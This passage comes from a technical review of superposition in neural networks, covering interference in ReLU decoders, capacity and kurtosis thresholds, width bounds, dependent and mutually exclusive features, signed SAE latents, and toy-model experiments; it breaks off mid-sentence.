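A feature that is present adds 1 to its own readout. At p = 0.1, the noise is larger than this signal, so the readout is nearly useless. At p = 0.001, the signal is about seven standard deviations of the noise.

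Absent features outnumber present ones by a thousand to one, so even rare false alarms add up. Suppose an input has exactly ten features present, and the decoder counts a feature as present if its readout is above 0.5. Each absent feature has about a 0.0002 chance of crossing this threshold, which gives around two false alarms among the 9,990 absent features. A threshold of 0.7 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the decoder then misses one of the ten real features on roughly one input in eight. The best bias is therefore more negative than one might guess from the signal's size alone.

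False alarms are also why log n appears in the theorems. As n grows, the noise must shrink, though only slowly, so that none of the n readouts crosses the threshold by chance. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a ReLU decoder with suitable biases identifies exactly which features are present, with high probability, if the expected number of present features, np, is well below m/log n and the overlaps are small. The theorem describes how the requirement grows, but its constants are too pessimistic to be useful for a layer of 500 dimensions. With 10,000 features and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the guarantee holds only up to an average of 0.7 present features per input, even if all overlaps are as small as geometry allows.

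If the decoder must succeed on every pattern of k features instead of nearly every random one, k can only be of order √m. Random overlaps are about 1/√m in size. k overlaps with mixed signs typically add up to √(k/m), but some patterns contain only overlaps of the same sign, and these add up to k/√m.

An example that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use shows the difference. It has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are present, an absent feature reads at most 3/7 and a present one at least 5/7, so any threshold between those values separates them. If four are present, an absent feature can read 4/7, but the same feature can also read 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 on another input where it is present, so no threshold always works. The paper also shows a pattern of six features that the decoder identifies correctly. With four or more features present, the decoder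 fails on some patterns, but when features are independent the overlaps usually have mixed signs and partly cancel.

### Capacity and the kurtosis threshold

So far the comparison has been between given arrangements of features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask how a layer should divide its dimensions between features of different importance. They define the capacity of feature i as

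Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair, 2/3 for each of three directions at 120 degrees, and 0 for a dropped feature. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as feature dimensionality. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so they are a budget that the layer can divide in many ways. The budget does not limit the number of features, since a layer can give a thousand features a small share each.

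For independent features with the same variance, a feature's capacity also equals the squared correlation between the feature and its linear readout. For example, a linearly decoded antipodal pair has an R² of 1/2. Total capacity cannot exceed m, so a linear readout that spreads its accuracy over more features has to be less accurate on each.

To find the best division, Scherlis and colleagues use a model with a different task from the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. It does not reconstruct its input. Instead, it has to compute a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than there are features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of them. The features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Up to this point the model knows nothing about sparsity. The distribution of the feature values enters only through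 its kurtosis κ:

expected loss = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from giving features the wrong weight, including dropping them entirely. The second is the loss from overlaps. When a neuron squares a sum of two features, the result includes their product, but the correct answer contains no products. Greater kurtosis increases the loss from dropping features and doesn't change the loss from overlaps.

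What decides between sharing and dropping is how the value of additional capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. After choosing the best length for each direction, Scherlis and colleagues find that a little more capacity for feature i reduces the loss at the rate

2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns to capacity diminish, and the best layer may spread capacity over many features. If κ is below 3, returns increase, so any feature that gets capacity should get a whole dimension, and the best layer represents the m most important features and ignores the others. If κ is exactly 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, returns are constant.

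The distribution of a feature's values determines which presence rates p give a kurtosis above 3. A present-or-absent feature, shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This is above 3 if p is below about 0.21, or if p is above about 0.79, when absence is the rare event. For a feature that is uniform between −a and a when present, Scherlis and colleagues calculate a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which is above 3 if p is below 0.6. If the values are Gaussian when present, the kurtosis is 3/p, so any sparsity is enough.

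Even past the threshold, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The most important still get a dimension each, and the least important get nothing. Features share if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is the cutoff that makes the capacities add up to m. For present-or-absent features, the top of this range is 1.1 times the bottom at p = 0.2, 3.6 times at p = 0.1 and 48 times at p = 0.01. So features can share at p = 0.2, but only if they are nearly equal in importance.

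The threshold of 0.21 is lower than the 1/3 or 1/2 of the two-feature example because the quadratic model adds everything into one output and has no ReLU that could remove interference on an absent feature. These thresholds depend on the task, so none of them is a general boundary.

Kurtosis matters here whether or not any feature is ever absent. Olshausen and Field's image coefficients, with a kurtosis of 20, would be well above the threshold even if varying contrast produced all of that kurtosis. But the coefficients would then not be independent, since high contrast makes all of them large at once, and the formula for the loss would no longer apply.

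### How wide a layer must be

The reverse question is how many dimensions a layer needs for n features when at most k are present at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the claim that activations are a weighted sum of feature directions from the claim that one fixed linear map can read the features back. Researchers often treat these as one claim, but meeting the second requires a much wider layer.

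The compressed-sensing width, of order k log(n/k), is enough for exact recovery if the decoder can solve an optimisation problem for each input. The problem is to find, among all the sets of feature values that would produce h, the one with the smallest total magnitude.

For a single linear map, Garg and colleagues require the error on every feature to stay below a fixed ε for every input with at most k features present and values between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log n is enough. Each of the k features can add its overlap to the error, so overlaps below ε/k suffice. Random directions have overlaps that small once the width is of order (k/ε)² log n.

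The harder part of the paper shows that no other design does much better, even if the decoder reads features along different directions from those the layer uses to store them. Any design needs at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. If the layer is narrower, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least 2k features interfere this much with some single feature. At least k of them shift its readout the same way, so an input containing those k has an error above ε.

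Adding a bias and ReLU doesn't lower this bound, provided k is below √n. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either present or absent, and require only that the output be positive when a feature is present and zero when it is absent. Since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, if a decoder of this kind succeeds, some threshold on the linear readout also succeeds.

The bound is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU was decisive, because the two have different criteria for success. In the example, the criterion is average squared error, which the ReLU reduces by removing the errors on inputs with one feature. The bound requires success on every permitted input, including those on which all the interference has the same sign. The result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues falls between the two. For random inputs, their ReLU decoder needs a width of order k log n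 to be right nearly always.

The following figures are for 10,000 features and leave out the constants, which the theorems don't specify or give only loosely, so only the comparison between rows means much:

| Decoder | What it must achieve | Width grows as | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Exact values, every input | k log(n/k) | 69 | 265 |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Presence, nearly every random input | k log n | 92 | 461 |
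| One linear map | Small error, every input | k² log n | 921 | 23,026 |

The last figure is more than twice the 10,000 dimensions needed to give each feature its own, so at k = 50 this guarantee is no use for sharing dimensions.

Papers on superposition often state that a layer can store exponentially many features, and Garg and colleagues confirm this even for a linear decoder. The statement holds for a fixed k, which means that features must become rarer on average as more are added. If each input contains only ten features, for example, doubling n halves the average presence rate. With a fixed p, k is about np and grows with n. By the rule for random inputs, a layer can then store only about m/(p log n) features. Leaving out constants, this is 1/(p log n) features per dimension, or roughly a hundred if p is 0.001.

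### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer also has to compute features that the previous layer didn't contain, and computing features takes more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that compute many logical combinations at once. Such a network might combine "is in French" and "mentions a dog" into "is in French and mentions a dog", and do the same for thousands of other pairs from a given list. The inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition.

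Up to constant factors, storing N such outputs can take as few as log N neurons, while computing them takes at least √(N log N). For a million outputs, ignoring the constants, that is 14 neurons compared with about 3,700. So m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. This limit still allows many more features than neurons, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential.

The proof is a counting argument. A network design that can handle any list of N pairs needs a different parameter setting for each list, and specifying one list takes on the order of N log N bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the weights between layers form an m × m matrix, m² must be at least of that order. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some mistakes. For inputs with a small fixed number of features present, they also construct an error-free network that comes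 close to the limit, with about √N log N neurons.

The bound applies to a design that must be able to compute every list of pairs, so a particular list with a convenient pattern could need fewer neurons. It also depends on the inputs and outputs being in superposition. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, in which each input and output has its own neuron, uses fewer hidden neurons than their bound. This is consistent with the counting argument, because each hidden neuron in that construction has many more weights.

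This limit barely depends on the presence rate. The proof holds even when no input contains more than two features, so making features rarer than that does not let a layer compute substantially more of them.

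## Theory for dependent features: what co-occurrence and exclusion change

When features are independent, the presence rate p determines the co-occurrence rate q. This doesn't hold for groups like the chess features or pairs like "is in French" and "is in Hindi". The loss from storing two features in opposite directions depends on q, so a calculation for real features has to let q vary separately from p.

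### Two features with any co-occurrence rate

Shi and colleagues explain qualitatively that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference, while features that often occur together may need separate directions, or directions that point the same way. Simple arithmetic can extend their two-feature example to quantify this effect, though the extension is not a published result. It compares three fixed codes and doesn't determine which of them training would find.

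As before, a layer has one dimension for two binary features, each present on a fraction p of inputs. Both are present on a fraction q of inputs, exactly one on 2(p − q), and neither on 1 − 2p + q.

The first code uses opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, with the ReLU decoder. It makes an error only when both features are present. The squared error is then 2, so the expected error is 2q.

The second code stores both features in one shared direction with weight 1/√2 each, so h = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Reading h back with the same weight gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both features. This is correct when both are present or both are absent. When only one is present, both outputs are 1/2 and the squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This happens with probability 2(p − q), so the expected error is p − q.

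The third code uses the dimension for feature 1 and always predicts feature 2's average value. Its error is p(1 − p) for any q.

| p | q | How the features are related | Opposite directions, 2q | Shared direction, p − q | Dropping one, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Independent | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | Usually together | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
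| 0.4 | 0 | Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | Independent | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Opposite directions beat a shared one when 2q is below p − q, which means q/p is below 1/3. The ratio q/p is the chance that one feature is present given that the other is. A shared direction beats dropping a feature whenever q is above p², which means whenever the features are positively correlated. Dropping a feature is the best of the three options only if p is above 1/3 and q is in a narrow range (between 0.12 and 0.16 at p = 0.4).

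For rare features, exclusion reduces the error of opposite directions only slightly, because that error, 2p², was already small. At p = 0.1, it falls from 0.02 to 0, while dropping a feature would give an error of 0.09. At p = 0.005, the reduction is about 1% of the error from dropping a feature. At p = 0.4, opposite directions were worse than dropping a feature, and exclusion makes them exact. Two features that are not sparse, each present on 40% of inputs, can therefore share a dimension without error if they never occur together.

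Sparsity can't make up for frequent co-occurrence in the same way. When p is small, storing two features in opposite directions gives about 2q/p times the error of dropping one of them. If each feature is present four out of five times that the other is, opposite directions give about 60% more error, whether p is 0.01 or 0.001.

Better decoders would change some of these numbers. Tuning the bias lowers the error of the opposite directions a little if their length is also adjusted so that a feature present alone still reads as 1. In the last row, these two changes lower the error to 0.222, just below the error of dropping a feature. A decoder with separate weights could also use feature 1 to predict a dropped feature 2. When two features with p = 0.4 exclude each other, this lowers the error of dropping from 0.24 to 0.13. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues can't do this, because it decodes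 each feature along the same direction it uses to encode it, and a dropped feature has no direction. No decoder can improve on p − q for the shared direction, because h is the same whichever of the two features is present.

Two features can share a direction without being correlated. For the toy model without a bias, Elhage and colleagues compared three candidates: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and giving them opposite directions. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath calculated the expected loss exactly and found another regime. As Shi and colleagues report, when both features are important and not sparse, both weights can settle near 1/√2 even if the inputs are uncorrelated. The arithmetic for features that are either present or absent gives the same pattern. Without a bias, a dropped feature is reconstructed as zero and adds p to the expected loss,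 so for independent features the shared direction always beats dropping one, and it beats opposite directions once p is above 1/3.

### Common features with rare partners

Exclusion can matter a lot for a rare feature if its partner is common and important. Suppose "is Python code" is present on a tenth of inputs, an obscure fact is relevant to one input in 10,000, and errors on the Python feature count a hundred times as much as errors on the fact. If the two are independent, they occur together on one input in 100,000. Each co-occurrence produces a weighted error of 101, so storing them in opposite directions gives an expected error of about 0.001, ten times the error from dropping the fact. If the two never occur together, storing the fact opposite the Python feature adds no error.

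Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that language models may do this. They expect crucial features, such as detecting Python code, to be the most likely to have their own neurons. But even an important, common feature is probably anti-correlated with some rare features, and the model may store it in superposition with them. Because rare features are hard to detect, a neuron shared in this way could easily appear to respond to only one feature.

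### What exclusion looks like as a correlation

The correlation coefficient ρ of two present-or-absent features with the same presence rate satisfies

q = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Setting q to zero gives ρ = −p/(1 − p) for mutually exclusive features. This is −0.67 at p = 0.4, −0.11 at p = 0.1 and −0.001 at p = 0.001, so in a table of correlations, rare features that exclude each other are almost indistinguishable from independent ones. Counting co-occurrences directly takes a lot of data. Two independent features with p = 0.001 occur together once in a million inputs on average, so a sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of containing no co-occurrence.

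Positive correlations have no such limit, since ρ can reach 1 at any presence rate. Rare features can therefore occur together far more often than they would by chance, but only very slightly less often.

The correlation also determines how well a linear decoder does with opposite directions. If v is the variance of each feature, the covariance of x₁ with h = x₁ − x₂ is (1 − ρ)v, and the variance of h is 2(1 − ρ)v. The share of feature 1's variance that the best linear readout accounts for is then

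R² = (1 − ρ)/2

This is 1/2 for independent features, as in the earlier calculation, and 1/(2(1 − p)) for mutually exclusive ones. The latter is 0.56 at p = 0.1, 0.83 at p = 0.4 and 1 at p = 1/2. At p = 1/2, one of the two features is always present, so x₂ = 1 − x₁, and ordinary linear compression can store both in one dimension without a ReLU.

Prieto and colleagues state the general result that a linear decoder with m dimensions recovers all the features if their covariance matrix has rank m or less, which is approximately true of text data. The interference on each feature is then proportional to its signal. For example, if two features are exact opposites with weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, each contributes half of the deviation of feature 1's readout from its average. Removing the interference would make the reconstruction worse.

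Larger exclusive groups don't benefit from this. Suppose exactly one of twelve equally likely features is present on every input. The twelve values always add up to 1, which saves one dimension, but the variance is spread evenly over the remaining eleven dimensions. With two dimensions, a linear decoder accounts for only 2/11 (18%) of the variance. Storing many exclusive features in a few dimensions still depends on a non-linear decoder.

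### Groups with at most one member present

In an exclusive group, each input contains at most one feature. If we expand the toy model's loss by the number of features present, the expansion therefore stops at L₁, the one-feature term, however common the features are. For independent features, L₁ dominates only if inputs contain far fewer than one feature on average.

If the features can take any positive value and the decoder has no bias, reconstruction is exact when each direction has length 1 and no overlap within the group is positive. At most 2m such directions fit in m dimensions. To prove this, we can pick one direction u and remove the component along u from all the others. Their overlaps with u were zero or negative, so this step cannot increase the overlaps among them. Only a direction exactly opposite to u disappears, so the step removes one dimension and at most two directions,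 including u. A line holds at most two such directions, so a plane holds at most four, and m dimensions hold at most 2m.

Antipodal pairs reach this limit, and they require exclusion only within each pair, not among all features. Features in different pairs are orthogonal, so they can occur together without interfering. If 1,000 features can be sorted into 500 pairs whose two members exclude each other, 500 dimensions can represent all 1,000 exactly, even when an input contains 500 of them, which is far more than any argument from sparsity allows.

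### Twelve features on a circle

If features are only ever present or absent, a negative bias lets a layer go beyond 2m. Take twelve mutually exclusive features and place their directions in a plane, 30 degrees apart. Let s be the squared length of each direction and b the bias. When a feature is present, its own readout should be 1 and its nearest neighbours' should be 0:

s + b = 1

s cos 30° + b = 0

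Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s = 1/(1 − cos 30°), which is about 7.46, so b is about −6.46. Features further round the circle have negative readouts, and an empty input gives every feature a readout of b, which is also negative. ReLU sets all of these to zero. Two dimensions therefore hold twelve features without error, three times the 2m limit.

One drawback of this code is its large weights. The squared lengths add up to about 90, compared with 12 if each feature had its own dimension. For k features on a circle, the squared length s of each feature grows roughly as k²/20, and it reaches about 507 for a hundred features. Many networks train with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so works against such codes.

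If the directions have length 1 instead, the readouts before the bias are 1 for the feature that is present and 0.87 for its neighbours. This margin of 0.13 is much smaller than the margin of 1 for features at right angles, so much less noise is enough to confuse two neighbours. The code also can't represent intermediate values. With the larger weights, a feature at 0.9 reads as 0.25, and anything below 0.87 reads as zero.

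The exclusion also has to be reliable. If two features 60 degrees apart occur together, the output for the absent feature between them is 6.46 instead of 0. For two features picked at random from the circle, the squared error averages about 39, compared with 2 for a collision in an antipodal pair. Two dimensions could instead store four of the features as two antipodal pairs and drop the other eight, with an error of 0.61. The circle loses its advantage over this alternative once about 1.5% of inputs contain two of its features.

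With more dimensions, this requires much shorter vectors and a smaller bias. In four dimensions, sixteen features can point to the corners of a four-dimensional cube, where each coordinate is either plus or minus the same number. Exact readout then needs only a squared length of 2 and a bias of −1. In m dimensions, the same construction holds 2ᵐ exclusive features with a squared length of m/2. Precision sets the ultimate limit. Shi and colleagues note that if each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, m dimensions can represent at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ different messages. With R = 1 and δ = 0.5, that is 25 messages in two dimensions and 625 in four.

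The 2m limit for real-valued features also assumes that the decoder reads each feature along the direction that stores it. If the reading directions can differ from the storing directions, one extra dimension removes the limit. For example, twelve exclusive features can be spaced evenly around the circle, each with a third coordinate of 1. A feature with value x then puts x into the third dimension, which can serve as a bias that scales with the feature. Reading feature i as 7.46 times its overlap in the plane minus 6.46 times the third coordinate returns x for the feature that is present and zero or less for the rest. Three dimensions can therefore hold twelve exclusive features with any positive values, compared with six when the decoder reads along the storing directions.

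This works because an exclusive group contains less information than its size suggests. Identifying which one of twelve equally likely features is present takes log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. Twelve independent features with p = 1/12 have the same presence rates but carry 4.97 bits, because an input may contain none of them or several. With independence, 26% of inputs would contain two or more features, and the circle would fail on most of those inputs.

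### How many features are present at once

Dependence also changes how much the number of present features varies between inputs. For example, if 10,000 features are each present with probability p = 0.001, inputs contain ten of them on average. The features could be independent, come in blocks of ten that always appear together, or form ten exclusive groups of 1,000, with exactly one member of each group present in every input.

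| Arrangement | Average number present | Standard deviation | Most present on 99.9% of inputs | Others present alongside a given feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3.2 | 21 | 10 |
| Blocks of ten | 10 | 10 | 50 | 19 |
| One from each of ten exclusive groups | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The two theorems about width depend on k, the largest number of features that a layer must handle at once. Under the k² rule for one linear map, a layer that must handle 99.9% of inputs has to be about 25 times as wide for blocks as for exclusive groups. Under the k log n rule for a ReLU decoder, it has to be five times as wide, but that rule is for random inputs and may not apply to block-structured data.

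Two features in the same exclusive group have a correlation of only −0.001, and features in different groups are independent. The correlation is too weak to notice in any one pair, but there are about five million pairs within groups, and together they remove all of the variation in the layer's total.

Blocks are harmful here only because several can occur together. If exactly one of the 1,000 blocks is present on each input, exactly ten features are again active each time, and every feature still has p = 0.001. Natural text is probably closer to this than to independent blocks, since a text about chess is seldom also about tax law. A layer could then keep features within a block at right angles, as trained toy models tend to do with correlated sets, and let features from different blocks overlap.

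### Two features or one signed feature

When two exclusive features form an antipodal pair, we can equally describe h as a single signed feature, as with the opposite pairs of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. The layer is the same under both descriptions, but the number of features changes. Two features in one dimension meet the definition of superposition that Prieto and colleagues use. A single signed feature has the dimension to itself, a linear readout recovers it exactly, and there is no gain from sharing a dimension to explain.

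Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue for signed features in *AbsTopK*. An SAE whose latents can't be negative has to split an axis such as male to female into two latents or lose one side of it. They show that three common kinds of SAE each amount to one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm, with a penalty that also forbids negative values. Without that restriction, the same derivation gives their AbsTopK SAE, which keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values. One of its latents was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in sentences that differed only in that word. They report better reconstruction than with two of the non-negative kinds in tests on four language models. But a signed latent saves just as much space when its two sides hold unrelated features that happen to exclude each other, so better reconstruction doesn't show whether a latent holds one signed feature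 or two exclusive ones.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the two sides of such latents mean. Their SAE also has signed latents, each of which stays at zero until its input passes a threshold in either direction. They calculate that if a fraction r of all features come in opposite pairs, an SAE with signed latents needs H(1 − r/2) latents instead of H. For example, if a fifth of 10,000 features are in pairs, it needs 9,000 latents.

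Wieciech and colleagues' SAE, with 16,384 latents, reconstructed activations from the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B about as well as an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768. This is weak evidence that opposite pairs are common, because an ordinary gated SAE with 16,384 latents also did about as well, and many latents in the larger one never became active. Between 4% and 77% of the signed latents were measurably active on both sides, depending on the model and the location within it. Wieciech and colleagues warn that this percentage isn't an estimate of r, since a latent can combine unrelated features.

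In a blinded audit, judges could seldom name an opposition between a latent's two sides, or between nearly opposite latents in the ordinary SAE. Most of these pairs are therefore probably not axes like "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", at least not ones a judge can recognise. However, intervening on a single signed latent gave control in both directions, while intervening on a pair of opposite non-negative latents did not. The audit favours the interpretation that two features share a direction, while the intervention gives some support to the interpretation that there is one signed variable.

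How later layers use h would be better evidence than the geometry or the labels. If they use it linearly, so that raising and lowering h have opposite effects throughout the network, one signed feature is the simpler description. If some neurons respond only to positive h and others only to negative h, with unrelated effects, there are two features.

The circle of twelve is ambiguous in the same way, because the cosine and sine of one angle describe every point on it. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which are yes-or-no properties that a linear classifier can detect, from value-coding features, which are real numbers that a linear map can read. They trained a small network to identify the quadrant in which one American city lies relative to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Treating each city as a feature that excludes all the others describes the inputs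 correctly, but the network computes with each city's two map coordinates. Linear probes could read these coordinates from the network's embeddings with an R² of 0.98 on cities that the probes had not seen. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that carry the coordinates, and to 22%, about chance, when they removed only those directions.

### Composition as another way to code exclusive items

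Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a more general choice between listing items and describing them by their properties. He uses four codes for coloured shapes that Thorpe proposed in 1989, in which every neuron is either on or off. For four shapes in four colours, the codes compare as follows:

| Thorpe's name | How it works | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 |
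| Semi-local | One neuron for each colour and one for each shape | 8 |
| Semi-distributed | The colours share one set of neurons and the shapes share another | 6, for example |
| Highly distributed | Each coloured shape has its own pattern across all the neurons | 4 |

Olah argues that ranking these codes by how widely each spreads an item over the neurons mixes up two different strategies, composition and superposition. The semi-local code saves neurons by composition, since it represents a green square as green plus square. The highly distributed code goes back to treating the sixteen coloured shapes as unrelated items and uses superposition to save neurons, which works only because no two of the shapes ever occur together.

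The two strategies compete for the same patterns, and a layer of m on-or-off neurons has only 2ᵐ of them. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so at most m such features fit. If the features never occur together, as in the code that uses the corners of the cube, each needs only one pattern and 2ᵐ of them fit, but reading them back requires a non-linearity. Four neurons can therefore hold four features that combine freely or sixteen that exclude one another.

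The codes also differ in what the next layer can compute from them. From the local code, a single neuron can select any set of items, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. No linear threshold can make that selection from the semi-local code, because the two selected patterns have the same sum as the two excluded ones. In the highly distributed code, a neuron generally can't even select everything green. The circle of twelve is also limited, since one ReLU neuron can pick out three neighbouring features but can't pick out two opposite ones while excluding the rest.

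Olah expects layers to mix the strategies in practice. Features do combine, but usually only a few at a time because they are rare, and many exclude one another, which rules out particular combinations. A layer can store other features in the patterns that these missing combinations leave unused.

The semi-distributed code shares neurons only among features that exclude each other. In Olah's example, neurons A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square. Each object has only one colour and one shape, so colours can share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. Every input has both a colour and a shape, so the code uses separate neurons for the two.

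## Experiments on synthetic data

The theory sections compared arrangements of features chosen in advance. Training has to find an arrangement by changing the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and it can get stuck on the way. Experiments on synthetic data show which arrangement training reaches, because the experimenter controls how often each feature is present and which features occur together, and can read every feature's direction off the weights. Elhage and colleagues ran most of these experiments in 2022, training the toy model and several variants of it.

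### Independent features in a narrow layer

The simplest run has five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features are dense, the trained model gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension and drops the other three. At p = 0.2 it stores four features as two antipodal pairs and still drops the fifth. At p = 0.1 it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so they have a positive overlap, which the model offsets with negative biases.

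The main runs have 20 features and five dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured two quantities for each feature. The first is the length of its direction, which is about 1 if the model stores the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The second is the sum of its squared overlaps with all other features, which is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself and 1 or more if the others together can produce as strong a readout as the feature itself.

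The linear baseline stored the five most important features at every sparsity. The ReLU model did the same when all features were always present. As the presence rate p fell, the ReLU model began to store extra features. It first paired the less important ones in opposite directions, while the most important features kept their own dimensions longest. At the lowest presence rates, every feature shared dimensions with others, and positive overlaps and negative biases appeared. Runs with 80 features in 20 dimensions appeared to follow the same sequence at a larger scale.

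In comments published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI each reported reproducing these basic results with their own code. But the plots they list all concern independent features, and none of the three comments mentions replicating the experiments on correlated or anti-correlated features.

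### Two features and one dimension

Many things change at once in the 20-feature runs, so Elhage and colleagues also trained models with two features and one dimension to isolate how a model handles a single feature. The first feature had an importance of 1, the second feature's importance ranged from 0.1 to 10, and the presence rate of both ranged from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten models for each combination, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

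The trained model either dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or dropped the first and gave the second the dimension to itself. The borders between these regions are mostly sharp. Calculating which of the three fixed arrangements has the lowest loss gives much the same map. It also explains the sharp borders, because the best weights jump where the loss of one arrangement drops below that of another. The border of the antipodal region is at p = 4/7, as calculated earlier, if the features are equally important, and at p = 0.16 if one is ten times as important as the other. Three features in two dimensions gave a similar map.

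McGrath's exact calculation, which leaves out the bias, adds what he called the "confused feature" regime, in which both features share one direction. For equally important features with values between 0 and 1, sharing a direction beats using opposite directions once p is above 4/7. Its advantage over dropping a feature disappears if the dropped feature gets a tuned bias.

Sachan's loss surfaces also explain some of the irregularities in the trained models. Near the point where the three regions meet, the best weights shift smoothly with p, which blurs the borders. Elsewhere the surface has two separate minima, and sometimes far fewer starting points lead to the lower one, so training may often settle in the higher one. Sachan added that the maps look quite different with other activation functions. The three outcomes are probably general, but the presence rates at which one replaces another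 are specific to this model.

### Features per dimension

With hundreds of equally important features, a different regularity appears. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions and calculated the number of dimensions per stored feature,

D* = m / Σᵢ |wᵢ|²

The sum in the denominator roughly counts the stored features, since each contributes about 1. D* falls overall as features become rarer, but it stays close to 1 and then close to 1/2 over ranges of sparsity. At 1/2, the layer stores 60 features in 30 antipodal pairs and drops the other 340. Sixty is the most that 30 dimensions can hold without positive overlaps, so over this range the trained models avoid positive interference by leaving out 85% of the features.

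The capacities of individual features also cluster, at 3/4 (four features in three dimensions, as a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2, 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions). A 30-dimensional layer splits into many small blocks of this kind at right angles to each other, so features in different blocks do not interfere. The number of features makes little difference as long as it far exceeds the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored.

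Feature capacities also change in jumps during training. In a run that ended with every feature in an antipodal pair, the loss dropped suddenly when individual features jumped from one capacity to another.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was too elegant to be entirely general, and later evidence supports them. Shi and colleagues point out that the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues tends to form one large block of shared dimensions, whereas the ReLU model forms many small shapes. The plateau at 1/2 occurs in the ReLU model because negative overlaps do not increase the loss when only one feature is present.

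All 400 features had the same presence rate, unlike natural features. A smaller experiment varied the rate of just one feature. Five equally important features with p = 0.05 form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one of them is present more often, the other four move away from it, and when it is rarer, they move closer. At about two fifths of the others' rate (p = 0.02), two antipodal pairs replace the pentagon, and the model no longer represents the rare feature. Training often ended in the shape with the higher loss, so the researchers trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

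An attacker can exploit interference even if it is rare in the training data. Elhage and colleagues searched for the change to an input that raises the error most, limiting the change to a tenth of the average input's size. Models with superposition were more than three times as vulnerable as models without it, and vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Such a change slightly activates many absent features that all overlap with the same target, a combination that almost never occurs in the sparse training data. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the inputs.

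### From one feature per neuron to several

The hidden layer of the toy model has no activation function, so its individual neurons have no special role. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a variant with h = ReLU(Wx), in which rotating the hidden layer does change the outputs. It had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was three quarters as important as the one before it. At each presence rate they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss:

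| Presence rate | Neurons with one feature | How the other neurons share | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | – | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 10 features in 5 neurons | 10 |

The shared neurons represent features with a kind of binary code. Where three features share two neurons, one feature activates both neurons and each of the others activates just one. At the lowest presence rates, each feature activates its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. The same layer can also contain both neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several, as in real networks.

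This variant has a weakness, which is that reconstructing the input does not need the hidden ReLU. Given a bias in the hidden layer, the model makes all its activations positive, so that the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues got round this by changing the task. Feature values now ranged from −1 to 1 and the model had to output their absolute values, which it can calculate as

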